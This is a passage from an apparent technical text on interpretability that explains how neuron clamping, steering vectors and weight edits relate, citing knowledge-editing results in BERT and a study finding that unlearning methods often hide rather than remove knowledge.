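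One remedy is to keep activations within the range that ordinary text produces, but that range has no sharp upper limit. Tigges and colleagues gave a model descriptions of neurons and had it write text to activate them. Some of this text produced higher activations than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The corpus maximum is only a rough guide, but clamping a neuron at several times that value is much more likely to put later layers in a state that no text would produce.

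Increasing a vector's strength can even change what kind of effect it has. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that steered a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each worked for one task but steered towards an unrelated task when added together. Hewitt was searching for vectors that behave this way, so these results don't show how often neurons' output vectors do. They do show that testing changes separately, each at one strength, can't establish what they will do at other strengths or together.

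### Temporary changes and weight edits

Setting an activation affects the model only while the intervention is running. An experimenter can limit the change to one prompt or one token and then run the original model again. Editing the weights changes every later run, although the two methods can have the same effect.

Here, a_i is a neuron's activation and w_i is its output vector. Replacing w_i with zero has the same effect as setting a_i to zero at every position on every input, and doubling w_i has the same effect as doubling a_i. Clamping a_i to a constant c has the same effect as replacing w_i with zero and adding c times the original w_i to the layer's output.

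Dai and colleagues also made edits of this kind. To replace one answer with another in BERT, they changed the output vectors of about four neurons to

w_i − t + 8t′,

where t and t′ are the embeddings of the old and new answers. The additional contribution is a_i·(8t′ − t), so it is large only where the neuron is active. The new answer became the top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons.

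They also tried to erase whole types of fact by setting the output vectors of 20 neurons to zero. For places of birth, this raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts the answers) by 106.6%, but raised perplexity on other facts by only 1.1%. For work locations, the increases were 141.2% and 10.1%.

ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, makes a similar point about a widely discussed edit by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra had improved a small Qwen model's maths performance by writing a program that changed some of the Qwen model's MLP output weights. The edit is equivalent to adding a fixed vector to a layer's output, scaled by a linear function of the layer's current activations. If a is the vector of those activations, adding the matrix v·sᵀ to the down projection adds (s·a)·v to the layer's output. Here v is the fixed vector, and s determines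 which activations control its scale. When s selects a single neuron, this is the kind of edit that Dai and colleagues made.

A permanent edit isn't necessarily more thorough than a temporary one. Shone and Dunlap examined open models that had been trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A wrong answer after a weight edit is therefore not enough to show that the information is gone, and the same is true of a wrong answer given while a neuron is clamped.
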